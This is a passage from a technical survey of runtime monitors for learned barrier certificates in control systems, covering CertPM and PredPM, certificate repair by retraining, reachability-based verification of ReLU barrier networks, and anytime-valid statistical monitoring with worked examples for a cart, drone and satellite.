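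In the experiments, the interval between samples was 0.1 seconds. Multiplying the flow test by 0.1 and rearranging shows that the monitor raises an alarm if B(xₙ₊₁) < 0.9 · B(xₙ). When B(xₙ) is positive, this means that B has lost more than a tenth of its value since the last sample. By the invariance proof, B would keep at least e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, of its value if the flow condition held throughout the interval. So an alarm when B(xₙ) is positive proves that the flow condition failed somewhere between the two samples, though not necessarily at xₙ.

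This argument requires exact measurements and a system without randomness. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* that a single transition can reveal a violation in a deterministic system. In a noisy system, the condition limits only the expected change of the certificate, so a single bad step could be due to chance.

As the cart coasts towards the wall at 8 m/s from 10 m away, samples taken every 0.1 seconds give B values of 2, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.4. At the second sample, B is 1.2 but the test requires at least 1.8, so the monitor raises an alarm. Braking can still prevent the crash if it starts within the next 0.15 seconds. A monitor that checks only the sign of B raises its alarm at 0.3 seconds, which is 0.05 seconds too late. With half a second between samples, both alarms would come too late.

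### What a negative B proves

CertPM's third check flags safe states where B is negative, but such states are compatible with all three barrier conditions. For example, the cart is in one when it is too close to the wall to stop but has not hit it yet. A violation of the separation condition is an unsafe state where B is at least 0. CertPM raises an alarm at every such state because its first check covers all unsafe states, but it records a safety violation rather than a fault in B.

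The third check is still informative because it can show that B is not a valid certificate for this policy. If B was positive at the start of the run and is negative now, the invariance proof implies that the flow condition failed along the way. This doesn't prove that the system will become unsafe, and the negative value alone doesn't identify the state where the condition failed. If the run started outside both the certified set and the initial set, a negative B doesn't even prove that the certificate is invalid.

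For runs that start with B > 0, the third check never raises the first alarm alone. When B turns negative between two samples, it has lost more than a tenth of its value, so the flow test for the earlier sample fails at the same moment. The third check then keeps raising alarms for as long as B stays negative, when the flow test no longer applies. A single failure of the flow condition can therefore produce a long series of alarms at states that violate no condition.

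### PredPM and its thresholds

The second monitor, the Predictive Policy Monitor (PredPM), estimates how much time is left. After each observation it computes three values:

- v_U, the time until the system could reach the unsafe set;
- v_S, the time until B could become negative;
- v_N, the time until the flow condition could fail.

Without a model, PredPM can't predict where the policy will steer the system. It instead treats the system as a point that can accelerate in any direction up to a limit a_max, and looks for the fastest way into the set in question. If S is that set, the problem is to minimise T subject to

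dx/dt = v, dv/dt = a, |a| ≤ a_max, x(0) = xₙ, x(T) in S.

Suppose a_max is 4 m/s² for the cart at the start of its run. If the cart accelerated towards the wall at this rate, it would cover the 10 metres in one second, so v_U = 1. Coasting would take 1.25 seconds. Under the same acceleration, B would reach 0 after about 0.12 seconds, so v_S ≈ 0.12. The flow condition already fails at the start, so v_N = 0.

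The estimates are pessimistic in that the imagined point heads for danger even when the actual policy would brake. They can also be too optimistic, because PredPM divides the time into steps and chooses the accelerations by gradient descent, which may miss the fastest route to danger. If it does, PredPM overstates the time left.

The user sets a threshold for each estimate, but Yu and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the monitor warns above or below it. In their introduction, it warns when the remaining time is below the threshold. In their formula, it warns when the estimate exceeds the threshold. They also write in the appendix that raising the threshold for v_N makes the monitor less sensitive, which is consistent with the formula. Taken literally, the formula would have the monitor warn when the drone has plenty of time left.

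The drone experiment supports the introduction over the formula. With thresholds of 0, 0 and −1 for the three estimates, PredPM found 146 violations, and with higher thresholds of 2, 2 and 0 it found 1,000. Under the formula, raising the thresholds could only reduce the number on the same runs. The appendix also equates thresholds of zero with CertPM, which found 548 violations, between the other two figures. Yu and colleagues therefore almost certainly implemented an alarm that is triggered when an estimate falls below its threshold.

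They do not fully explain the negative thresholds. They redefine v_U as the time needed to leave the unsafe set once the system is in it, and their plots show estimates below zero. Presumably, a negative value means the system is already in the set and needs that long to leave it. A threshold of −1 for v_N would then ignore breaches of the flow condition that the system could end quickly. In the plotted runs, v_S drops below zero before v_U does, so the certificate gives some advance warning.

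### Retraining on the flagged states

Yu and colleagues run both monitors on a simulator to collect training data and leave their use during deployment to future work. Henzinger and colleagues compare the procedure to the learner-verifier loop, with a monitor replacing the verifier. Each round has four steps.

1. Sample a number of initial states and run the system from each of them under the current policy.
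2. Observe each run at fixed times, and store every state at which the monitor raises an alarm.
3. Sort the stored states into three sets, which may overlap: initial states, unsafe states, and states where B ≥ 0.
4. Retrain the policy and B on these sets, using the same three loss terms as in the original training. To repair only the certificate, keep the policy fixed and retrain B.

The loop ends when the monitor finds no more violations. Each round has to start with new runs, because changing the policy changes dB/dt and can break the flow condition at states where it used to hold.

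The third step limits the effect of the mislabelled separation check. The algorithm discards any state that has negative B and is neither initial nor unsafe, because such a state belongs to none of the three sets. The long series of alarms after the system leaves the certified set therefore adds very little to the training data.

Only the flow term of the loss depends on the policy, and it covers only stored states with B ≥ 0, so only these states can change how the drone flies. An unsafe state where B is already negative adds nothing to the loss, because the separation term is zero there and the flow term doesn't apply. This may be one reason why recording collisions alone is a weak way to improve a policy. By the time the drone is in the unsafe set, a reasonably good B has turned negative, and the useful states are the earlier ones where B was still positive but falling too fast.

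### Results on the drone and the ship

The drone's state has eight variables: position, velocity and two tilt angles. The policy receives this state and those of the eight nearest other drones, and sets two angular accelerations and the vertical thrust. Yu and colleagues monitored 1,000 two-minute runs of 1,200 observations each. For comparison, they retrained the same starting networks with a monitor that checks only the unsafe set. They then tested each result on 50 further runs.

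| Monitor used for retraining | Violations found | Time outside the unsafe set | Time in the certified set | Time the flow condition held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting networks) | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Unsafe set only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| CertPM | 548 | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% |
| PredPM, thresholds 0, 0, −1 | 146 | 99.06% | 100.00% | 90.11% |
| PredPM, thresholds 0, 1, −5 | 355 | 98.67% | 100.00% | 90.12% |
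| PredPM, thresholds 2, 2, 0 | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100.00% | 91.67% |

Retraining with CertPM reduced the time in the unsafe set from 6.01% to 0.87%, or from about seven seconds to one in a two-minute flight. Retraining with only the unsafe-set monitor reduced it to 3.39%. This comparison is the best evidence that monitoring the certificate helps repair the policy. Yu and colleagues also conclude that CertPM is slightly better for repairing the policy and PredPM for repairing B. But the differences are 0.04 and about one percentage point, and without a measure of the spread between runs, they could be due to chance.

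The violation counts are hard to interpret. CertPM flags every unsafe state, so on the same runs it should record at least as many violations as the monitor that checks only the unsafe set. But it recorded 548 and that monitor recorded 878, so the two must have observed different runs or counted violations differently. More data does not seem to explain the better result, since PredPM reached 99.06% with only 146 recorded violations.

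The rate of 100% in the certified set reveals a fault in the repaired certificates. With each of the four certificate monitors, the drone still spent between 0.87% and 1.33% of the time in the unsafe set. If it was also in the certified set all the time, B was at least 0 at those unsafe states, which the separation condition forbids. Yu and colleagues read the 100% as showing that the separation condition always held, which is the same confusion as in CertPM's third check.

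Retraining can produce such a result just by raising B. A positive constant function satisfies the initial and flow conditions everywhere and puts every state in the certified set, whatever the policy does. It fails only the separation condition, so higher rates for the certified set and the flow condition are weak evidence of a better certificate unless someone also checks B at the unsafe states. The time spent outside the unsafe set does not depend on B, so the improvement in the policy still holds.

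The repair was incomplete even by its own measure, since the flow condition still failed 8 to 10% of the time. The monitor would have kept finding violations, so the loop had not reached its stopping point. For the separate task of reaching the destination, Yu and colleagues trained a Lyapunov function and repaired it together with the policy. After 25,000 monitored runs, which yielded 3,000 violations, the function decreased as required 91.32% of the time, up from 83.13%.

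The starting networks were also weaker than the best available. Yu and colleagues trained them from 10,000 sampled states using the method from *SABLAS* (Qin, Sun and Fan, 2022), but achieved lower safety rates than the nearly 100% reported in that paper. Further training of any kind might therefore have produced some of the improvement, and the study did not compare the repair with retraining on randomly chosen states. But Yu and colleagues also repaired the networks that Qin and colleagues had published, and again measured a higher safety rate over 50 runs. The drone also reached its destination in fewer steps on average after the repair.

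In the second benchmark, a ship moves along a river among 32 others. Its learned policy was already safe close to 100% of the time, but its barrier function often violated the conditions, so Yu and colleagues kept the policy fixed and retrained only B. They monitored 15,000 runs for the first round of retraining and another 20,000 for the second. On 50 test runs, CertPM then counted far fewer states with negative B and far fewer failures of the flow condition. These two counts are not enough, as the drone results show, because raising B everywhere would lower both. Ruling this out would also require testing B at states where the ship is in collision, which a safe policy hardly ever visits.

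Yu and colleagues claim no guarantee for a repaired policy. They say it could be worse than the original, although this never happened in their experiments. They recommend the method only for policies that already perform well, with a safety rate of at least 90%.

### Retraining with a teacher or a proof

A flagged state shows that something went wrong but not what the policy should have done instead. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, get this corrective action from a safety controller. At each step, the controller simulates the learned policy several steps ahead. If the simulated run becomes unsafe, the controller searches for a safe sequence of actions that starts with the policy's proposed action. If there is none, it substitutes another action. The policy then learns from the substituted actions, and an optimisation keeps the new policy as close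 as possible to the old one. But the controller needs at least an approximate model of the dynamics, which the drone benchmark does not provide.

If the safety controller takes over, the recorded run no longer shows where the policy would have gone. *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a controller based on a barrier function that records at each step how it would have corrected the policy's action, but does not intervene. The policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The training program keeps the corrections that look useful given how the run continued, along with uncorrected actions from successful runs, and fine-tunes the policy on them.

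Fine-tuning raised one policy's average success rate over ten tasks from 66.0% to 74.5% and reduced its average penalty for unwanted contact from 47.8 to 30.8. A controller that corrected the original policy's actions during the run had a similar penalty of 29.0 but lowered the success rate to 49.1%, because repeated corrections kept the arm away from objects it had to grasp. All the training data came from one of the ten tasks, so the improvement carried over to new ones. Cui and colleagues also reject any new policy that deviates too far from the original on held-out data. This reduces the risk that retraining makes the policy worse, but the check doesn't measure success or safety.

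Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied systems with random disturbances in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. They retrained a barrier function and a policy on runs recorded by a statistical monitor, and the share of unsafe runs on a simulated benchmark fell from 42.88% to 0.04%. They also deliberately disturbed a robot arm, for example by rotating its movement commands, and then used the recorded runs to correct the policy's outputs. Unsafe runs fell from 46.11% to 0.56%, and completed tasks rose from 6.67% to 56.11%. These improvements are much larger than the drone's, but the policies started out far worse, and Cao and colleagues tested the robot arm from the same initial positions before and after the update.

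A retrained certificate can also come with a proof if the dynamics are known. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repairs a verified certificate when a new obstacle appears after deployment. The method draws a box around the obstacle and changes the certificate only inside it, along with the policy there if necessary. A verifier then checks the barrier conditions inside the box and checks that the old and new certificates fit together wherever the system enters or leaves it. The method succeeded for all five new obstacles in four benchmarks, within tens of seconds on average, whereas retraining from scratch failed in most cases. The repaired policies lost an average of 16.2% of their reward. The method doesn't work for a system that engineers can only run and observe, because the verifier has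 to calculate which states the system can reach as it crosses the edge of the box.

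## Verifying the certificate over the states reachable next

CertPM tests the barrier conditions only at states the drone has already reached, so a pass does not show whether they will hold over the next tenth of a second. A full proof covers every future state, but most of the computing time goes into states the drone will never visit. Henzinger and colleagues propose a compromise in which the monitor works out, at each observation, where the system could be within the next few seconds and tries to prove the certificate over that region alone. If the proof fails, the monitor raises an alarm before the system can reach the states where the conditions may not hold.

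### Grid sizes for a space and for a trajectory

Suppose each of the d state variables lies between 0 and 1, and the quantity in a barrier condition changes by at most L per unit of distance. A grid with spacing c/L is enough to check the condition to a precision of c, because the quantity changes by at most c between neighboring grid points. Covering the whole space then takes about (L/c)^d points, while covering a trajectory of length 1 takes only about L/c.

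With L = 10 and c = 0.1, checking a trajectory takes 100 points, regardless of the number of state variables. Checking the whole state space takes 10,000 points for two variables, 10^12 for six, and 10^16 for the delivery drone's eight. At a million evaluations per second, checking the drone's whole state space would take more than 300 years.

This comparison is too favourable to the monitor. The trajectory isn't known in advance, so the monitor has to check a region with as many dimensions as the whole space. With six variables, a cube with sides of 0.05 requires 5^6 = 15,625 points, and one with sides of 0.1 requires a million. The saving is still enormous, but every doubling of the region's width multiplies the work by 64, and the monitor needs a new region at each observation. The method therefore depends on horizons short enough that the system can't go far.

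### The enclosure, the verifier and the timing

The monitor consists of an enclosure function and a verifier. The enclosure function, which Henzinger and colleagues call a local abstraction function, takes the states observed so far and a duration, and returns a set containing every state the system will pass through in that time. The verifier takes a set of states and returns 1 if the certificate conditions hold at every state in it, and 0 otherwise.

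If the verifier returns 1 for the enclosure, the conditions hold along the trajectory for that duration, because the trajectory lies inside the enclosure. If it returns 0, the system may never reach the violating state, so an alarm does not by itself show danger.

Verification takes time, and the system keeps moving while the monitor computes. Let ε be the time between observations, and let h be the safety horizon, for instance the time a vehicle needs to stop. The monitor should guarantee that whenever its current verdict is 1, the conditions hold from the start of the run until h seconds from now. The theorem says that this works if each check looks ahead by h + 2ε and finishes in less than ε:

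1. At time kε, the monitor observes the state and starts checking the interval from kε to (k+2)ε + h.
2. The check finishes before (k+1)ε. Until then, the monitor relies on its previous verdict.
3. The new verdict is in use from (k+1)ε until the next one replaces it at (k+2)ε.
4. Just before that replacement, the conditions must still hold for another h seconds, that is, until (k+2)ε + h. The checked interval ends exactly there.
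5. Each checked interval begins before the previous one ends, so together they cover the whole run without a gap.

One of the two extra periods covers the computation time, and the other covers the time the monitor spends using the verdict. By the same reasoning, if a slower verifier takes up to c seconds per check and the monitor starts a new check every ε seconds on a separate processor thread, the monitor must look ahead by h + ε + c.

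No check has finished during the first period, so the proof assumes that someone has already verified the first ε + h seconds. The published algorithm starts with a verdict of 1. After a failed check, the verdict stays at 0 for the rest of the run.

The theorem is about the certificate conditions, but it also implies safety because the invariance proof uses the flow condition only along the trajectory. If B is positive at the start, a verdict of 1 at time t means the system stays out of the unsafe set until t + h.

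The guarantee ends at t + h, whereas a full proof holds indefinitely. Giacobbe and colleagues name the finite horizon as a general limitation of monitors that forecast future states. This limitation matters little if the fallback controller can reach a permanently safe state within h seconds, as the cart's does by stopping.

### Activation regions and the boundary

Henzinger and colleagues built a version for barrier functions that are ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs max(0, y) for its input y. A neuron is active if y is positive. For a fixed set of active neurons, each active neuron outputs y and the rest output 0, so the whole network is linear. The patterns of active neurons therefore divide the state space into regions with flat faces, and B is linear in each.

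For example, let B = 2 − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂), a network with two neurons. If both are active, B = 2 − x₁ − x₂. If only the first is active, B = 2 − x₁, and if only the second is, B = 2 − x₂. If neither is active, B = 2. The boundary B = 0 passes through the first three regions but not the fourth, so a verifier that checks only the boundary can skip the fourth.

The ReLU version tests whether B can fall at states where B = 0, as in Nagumo's theorem, instead of testing the flow condition throughout the certified set. Within one region the gradient of B is a constant vector w, so

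dB/dt = w · (f(x) + g(x)u).

If the dynamics are linear, this expression is linear in the state and the action, so standard linear programming can find its minimum over the region. B has a kink where regions meet, so it has no gradient there. The conditions at these boundaries require the trajectory to move into a region in which B does not fall.

*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the static verifier that served as the baseline, also works along the boundary. It finds one boundary region, switches one neuron at a time to find the region's neighbours, and continues until it has listed the whole boundary. The number of regions grows quickly with the size of the network. In a spacecraft problem with six state variables, a network with two layers of eight neurons had 2,868 boundary regions, and one with four such layers had 6,371. Two layers of 16 neurons produced 204,175, even with a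 mild training penalty meant to reduce the number. A stronger penalty reduced it to 13,930. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) also enumerates the linear regions along the boundary, so the computation it needs depends on their number too.

The runtime monitor examines only the boundary regions that the system could reach soon:

1. Starting from the current state, it grows the set of reachable states one time step at a time, allowing any action within known limits. Henzinger and colleagues call this set a cone.
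2. If the cone reaches the horizon without touching the unsafe set, the monitor raises no alarm and does not examine B.
3. If the cone touches the unsafe set, the monitor picks an unsafe state in it. B should be positive at the current state and negative at the unsafe one, so a binary search along the line between them finds a point where B = 0.
4. The monitor checks the linear conditions in the region around that point, then in neighbouring regions whose patterns differ by one neuron, as long as they overlap the cone.
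5. It grows the cone by another step and checks the regions that the cone now overlaps, until it reaches the horizon. Any failed check triggers the fallback.

One difference between this procedure and the theorem is that step 2 allows B to violate its conditions inside the cone without raising an alarm. This is harmless because, if the cone contains no unsafe states, the system stays safe up to the horizon whatever B is.

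The other difference is that the guarantee has a gap, because a search that moves from neighbour to neighbour finds only one connected piece of the boundary. If there is an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the cone may contain two separate pieces, and a search that starts on the left piece may miss the one on the right. Zhang and colleagues note that their static search has to be repeated for each piece. The monitor, as written, starts from a single unsafe state, so it would need to repeat its search too.

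### The satellite study

In the test problem, one satellite approaches another and must stay within its line of sight. The state consists of three relative positions and three relative velocities, the action is the thrust along each axis, and the control interval is 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues ran SEEV on four barrier networks, then monitored 323 traces per network from random initial states. The last five columns show how many traces had a failed regional check, for horizons of 40 to 200 steps, or 4 to 20 seconds.

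| Layers × neurons per layer | Static verification | 40 steps | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | safe, 50.21 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × 8 | safe, 253.20 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 × 16 | no result after 2 hours | 5 | 26 | 63 | 113 | 164 |
| 16 × 16 | unsafe, 6.03 s | 5 | 31 | 68 | 124 | 181 |

The third network best supports the method, because the monitor found violations where two hours of static verification had produced no answer. For the fourth network, the static verifier found a counterexample in six seconds, so there was no need to fly with that certificate.

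The counts for the third network contain an error. The numbers of traces without a violation are the same as for the fourth network, and at 200 steps the traces with and without a violation add up to 306 instead of 323. Someone may have copied a row, in which case the violation counts could still be right.

With a longer horizon, the monitor found violations in far more traces. The larger cone overlaps more boundary regions, including many that the satellite would never have entered, so the additional violations do not mean that more satellites were in danger. The study does not report how many satellites left the safe region.

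The monitor's average time per step was far below the control interval of 100 ms. For the two smaller networks, it rose from about 2.5 ms at 40 steps to 4.1 and 8.2 ms at 200 steps. For the larger networks, it was 2.8 to 4.4 ms in traces without a violation and 5.1 to 10.4 ms in traces with one. But the theorem requires every check to finish in time, and the study reports only averages. Henzinger and colleagues warn that the monitor may have to check many regions when the system is close to the boundary, so the slowest steps probably occur there, where the verdict matters most.

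### One suitable action or all of them

The theorem requires a verifier that tests the conditions for the policy actually controlling the system. The monitor has access only to the limits on the policy's actions, not to the policy itself. It can therefore test either whether some permitted action prevents B from falling or whether every permitted action does.

Suppose the thrusters can change dB/dt by at most m in either direction at a given boundary state. Some action keeps dB/dt nonnegative if w · f(x) + m ≥ 0, and every action does if w · f(x) − m ≥ 0. Zhang and colleagues use the first, weaker condition, as is usual for control barrier functions. With unlimited thrust and a constant g, it holds automatically wherever the action affects B.

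Henzinger and colleagues write the policy's own action into their conditions but do not explain how the verifier evaluates it. Their results suggest that the verifier uses the weaker condition. The cone does not depend on B, so for the two smaller networks it should also have touched the unsafe set in about half of the traces at 200 steps. The boundary checks passed every time. If every action had to satisfy the condition, the checks would probably have failed wherever a satellite at the boundary could fire its thrusters outwards.

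The cart example shows how much this choice matters. The cart rolls towards the wall at 8 m/s, can brake or accelerate at up to 4 m/s², and needs 2 seconds to stop. With observations every 0.1 seconds, the monitor looks ahead by 2.2 seconds. In that time the cart could travel up to 8 × 2.2 + ½ × 4 × 2.2² ≈ 27.3 m, so the cone touches the wall whenever the cart is within that distance of it.

If every action must keep B from falling, the check fails at once, because accelerating at the boundary lowers B. The monitor then raises an alarm 27.3 m from the wall, although the cart needs only 8 m to stop. If only one action has to keep B from falling, the check passes, because full braking keeps B constant. It passes at every later observation until the coasting cart has crossed the boundary and can no longer stop in time.

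With the weaker condition, the theorem does not apply to the learned policy. The monitor then proves only that some action could keep the system safe at the boundary, which is useful if another controller takes over there and chooses that action. With the stronger condition, the guarantee holds for any policy that stays within the limits, but the monitor may reject most of the safe range.

### Enclosures for systems without a model

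The satellite study computed the cone from a known linear model and known thrust limits. Without a model, the enclosure has to come from data. A finite record of an arbitrary system does not limit what the system does next, so every data-based method adds assumptions.

*On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues, 2020) assumes a known limit on how fast the dynamics can vary from state to state. Suppose a system with one state variable, x, moved at a rate of 3 when x was 2, and the rate changes by at most 0.5 per unit of x. At x = 4, the rate must then be between 2 and 4. If the system also moved at a rate of 3.8 when x was 5, the rate at x = 4 must also be between 3.3 and 4.3. Together, these bounds place the rate between 3.3 and 4.

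Their algorithm combines such intervals over all recorded states and allows for bounded measurement noise. It then computes an enclosure for any set of permitted actions. The enclosure is sound if the assumed limits are correct and the time step is small enough. Djeumou and colleagues add that one can estimate the limits from data, but this weakens the guarantee. The recorded data must also be varied. For example, data from a controller that never used its engine contain no information about what the engine does.

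Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar (2025), in *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares*, keep a set of linear models consistent with the recent measurements and update it while the system runs. This suits a system that changes slowly, such as one whose parts wear. For non-linear systems, their proof also requires recorded data close to every state the system could reach within the horizon.

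The method estimates how close together the data are by taking the largest distance from any recorded state to its nearest recorded neighbour. This is a good estimate if the data are spread evenly. But if all the data come from ordinary flight, the recorded states are close to one another and the estimate is small, even when the drone is about to enter a situation it has never been in. The enclosure would then be too small in the rare cases the monitor is meant to catch.

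### Extrapolating from past states

A simpler approach is to continue the recent trajectory as a smooth curve. Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, do this with Taylor-based Predictive Monitoring (TPM), which needs neither a model nor the policy. It estimates the derivatives of each state variable from the latest samples by backward differences. With samples x₀, x₋₁ and x₋₂, taken τ seconds apart, the estimates are

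D₁ = (x₀ − x₋₁)/τ and D₂ = (x₀ − 2x₋₁ + x₋₂)/τ².

TPM then inserts them into a Taylor polynomial, so its prediction for s seconds ahead is x₀ + D₁s + D₂s²/2.

Suppose the cart has been braking fully for 0.2 seconds from 8 m/s, starting 10 m from the wall. Its last three distances from the wall are 10, 9.22 and 8.48 m, which give D₁ = −7.4 and D₂ = 4. TPM predicts that the distance one second later will be 8.48 − 7.4 + 2 = 3.08 m, but the true distance will be 3.28 m. The prediction is 0.2 m too low because D₁ is the average velocity over the last interval, when the cart was moving faster.

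The polynomial that Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues use does not pass through all the samples, although they remark that any method of fitting a polynomial of this degree to these samples would give the same prediction, since only one such polynomial passes through them all. Replacing s² with s(s + τ) gives that polynomial, which predicts exactly 3.28 m.

TPM missed fewer warnings than the time-to-collision method, which assumes constant velocity, on a model racing car that must stay at least 0.5 m from the edge of the track. With a half-second horizon and controllers that steer towards open space, TPM failed to warn at 711 of about 99,000 simulation steps that called for a warning, while time-to-collision failed at 19,011. With controllers that follow a planned path, TPM failed at 269 of about 246,000 such steps and time-to-collision at 11,232. On a simulated F-16 fighter jet, neither method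 missed a violation in 33.75 million steps, but TPM raised 20,309 false alarms and time-to-collision raised 298,477.

TPM did worse at longer horizons. At one second, it raised false alarms at 22.9% of all steps with the controllers that steer towards open space. It is a good early-warning method, but it doesn't satisfy the soundness theorem, which requires an enclosure containing every reachable state, because it returns only one predicted state for each future sample.

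Its published error bound does not make that prediction a sound enclosure, because the bound depends on the largest derivatives of the trajectory during the predicted period, and these can't be determined from past samples. For example, if the cart has braked steadily until now, the samples are the same whether the policy keeps braking or releases the brakes at the next moment. The bound also assumes a smooth trajectory, but a ReLU policy can change the acceleration abruptly.

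Even when the derivatives are known, the bound includes a remainder of order τ² of unspecified size. For the braking cart, the specified terms add up to 0.2 m at any horizon. But at 1.8 seconds ahead, the predicted distance is 1.64 m and the true distance is 2 m, an error of 0.36 m. If a monitor enlarged its prediction by only 0.2 m, the enlarged prediction would not include the true state.

A classical formula for polynomial interpolation gives the remainder explicitly. If the acceleration never exceeds A, a straight line through the last two positions, taken τ seconds apart, is wrong by at most A · s(s + τ)/2 after s seconds. This bound holds at every moment up to the horizon, so it gives a sound enclosure for the position. The speed would need a similar bound. For a coasting cart with A = 4 m/s², the error after 2.2 seconds is at most 10.1 m, and the cart could have travelled up to 27.7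 m, close to the 27.3 m calculated from its known speed and acceleration limit. Extrapolation can therefore satisfy the theorem, but only with a limit on future acceleration, and the satellite monitor already uses this kind of knowledge.

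## Testing the certificate as a statistical hypothesis

CertPM raises an alarm after a single bad step, but in a noisy system, such as a drone in gusty wind, one bad step could be due to chance. Cao and colleagues therefore treat the certificate's validity as a statistical hypothesis. Their anytime-valid monitor accumulates evidence against it over many steps and raises an alarm once the evidence is strong enough. If the certificate is valid, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm during a run is at most a level α that the user chooses, such as 5%. (This α is unrelated to the function α(B) that limits how fast a barrier function may fall.) The guarantee requires neither a model of the system nor the noise distribution.

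### Barrier conditions for noisy systems

The system now moves in discrete steps, and a random disturbance ω enters each one:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(xₖ), ωₖ).

The disturbances are independent and all have the same distribution. The sign convention is reversed, so low values of B are safe. B is a valid certificate if it meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state;
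- the drift condition: from every safe state x, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(x).

If the certificate's conditions hold, a system that starts at x₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀). To prove this, suppose the system freezes at the first unsafe state it enters. The expected value of B still never rises from one step to the next, so after N steps it is at most B(x₀). Let p be the probability that the system has become unsafe within N steps. B is at least 1 in those runs and nonnegative in the rest, so its expected value is at least p. Hence p ≤ B(x₀). This bound holds for every N, so it also holds for the infinite run.

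*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) credits the theorem to the 2007 paper by Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas. Many certificates use a weaker drift condition that lets the expected value of B rise by up to some β per step. By the same argument, the probability of becoming unsafe within N steps is then at most B(x₀) + βN, which is useful only over a finite horizon. Mathiesen and Calvert train neural networks to provide such finite-horizon guarantees in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022). *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) also requires B to be at most some η on the whole initial set, so that one bound covers every starting state.

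One of Cao and colleagues' test systems has a single state variable x and is safe while x lies between −1 and 1. The next state is (0.5 + 1.5ξ) · x(1 − x²), where ξ is a random number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The certificate is B = x². The square of 0.5 + 1.5ξ averages 1, so the expected next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², which is never more than x². From x = 0.4, where B = 0.16, the theorem guarantees safety with probability at least 84%.

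The true probability of staying safe is 100%, because the random factor is at most 2 in magnitude and x(1 − x²) never exceeds 0.385, so the state can't go beyond 0.77. Yet B rises in about 27% of the steps taken from x = 0.4, and a single step can raise it from 0.16 to 0.45. A monitor that raised an alarm at every rise would repeatedly reject a valid certificate.

### Ville's inequality

A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything observed so far, is at most its current value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a casino where no game favours the gambler. The barrier values of a noisy system form a supermartingale if the certificate is valid.

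The monitor needs a measure of evidence that remains valid however often someone checks it. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) give the example of a scientist who recalculates a p-value after each new subject and stops when it falls below 5%. If there is no real effect, each p-value has a 5% chance of falling below that threshold, but the chance that at least one does is typically greater. A runtime monitor would have the same problem with p-values because it tests after every step, perhaps hundreds of times per run.

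An e-process is a non-negative score whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, whatever rule determines when to stop. Every non-negative process that starts at 1 and is a supermartingale under the hypothesis is an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a process ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the hypothesis is true. A monitor can therefore check the score at every step and reject the hypothesis once the score reaches 1/α, while keeping the probability of a false rejection at or below α.

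The proof uses the same argument as for barrier functions. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 and quits on reaching 1/α, or after N games at the latest. No quitting rule can make unfavourable games profitable on average, so the expected final amount is at most 1. If p is the probability of reaching 1/α, the expected final amount is also at least p/α, because the gambler never has less than 0. So p/α ≤ 1, and p ≤ α. This is true for every N, and therefore for unlimited play.

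Jean Ville published the inequality in 1939. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), he called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, and the bound is "quite tight" in practice. The proof shows three ways the bound can be loose over a finite horizon: the gambler may overshoot 1/α, may finish with money but never reach 1/α, or may lose money on average. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces the inequality with an equation that accounts for this slack, and uses the equation to find lower thresholds that are still valid for particular processes.

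### From barrier values to an alarm

The score M starts at 1. At each step, the monitor updates it as follows:

1. Before the next observation, choose a bet λ ≥ 0 using only the states observed so far.
2. Observe the next state and compute the increment δ = B(xₜ₊₁) − B(xₜ).
3. Multiply M by 1 + λδ.
4. Raise an alarm if M ≥ 1/α.

If the certificate is valid, the expected increment δ is at most 0. The monitor fixes the bet λ before it sees δ, so the expected factor 1 + λδ is at most 1 and M is a supermartingale. If the monitor could choose λ after seeing δ, it could bet only on the rises, and M would grow even under a valid certificate.

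Ville's inequality also requires M to stay non-negative. Since B is never negative, it can fall by at most its current value. A bet of at most 1/B(xₜ) therefore keeps the factor non-negative.

With α = 5%, the alarm sounds when M reaches 20. Suppose B is 0.1 and λ is 5. A rise of 0.02 multiplies M by 1.1, and a fall of 0.02 multiplies it by 0.9. Together they multiply M by 0.99, so rises and falls roughly cancel, while a persistent upward trend compounds.

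The monitor stops when the system first becomes unsafe or when the episode ends, since the drift condition covers only safe states.

### The simplest bet

The simplest rule always bets the maximum, λ = 1/B(xₜ). The factor is then B(xₜ₊₁)/B(xₜ), and when the monitor multiplies these ratios, all the intermediate values cancel:

M = B(xₜ)/B(x₀).

The alarm sounds when B reaches B(x₀)/α, a rule Cao and colleagues call direct monitoring. It needs no tuning, but its sensitivity depends entirely on where the run starts. With α = 5%, the threshold is 0.2 for a run that starts at B = 0.01, 0.8 for one that starts at 0.04, and 2 for one that starts at 0.1.

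The conditions only require B to be at least 1 at unsafe states. If B(x₀) exceeds α, the threshold is above 1, so the system can become unsafe without an alarm. Cao and colleagues train neural barrier functions with B set to exactly 1 at every unsafe state, so in this case reaching an unsafe state never triggers the alarm.

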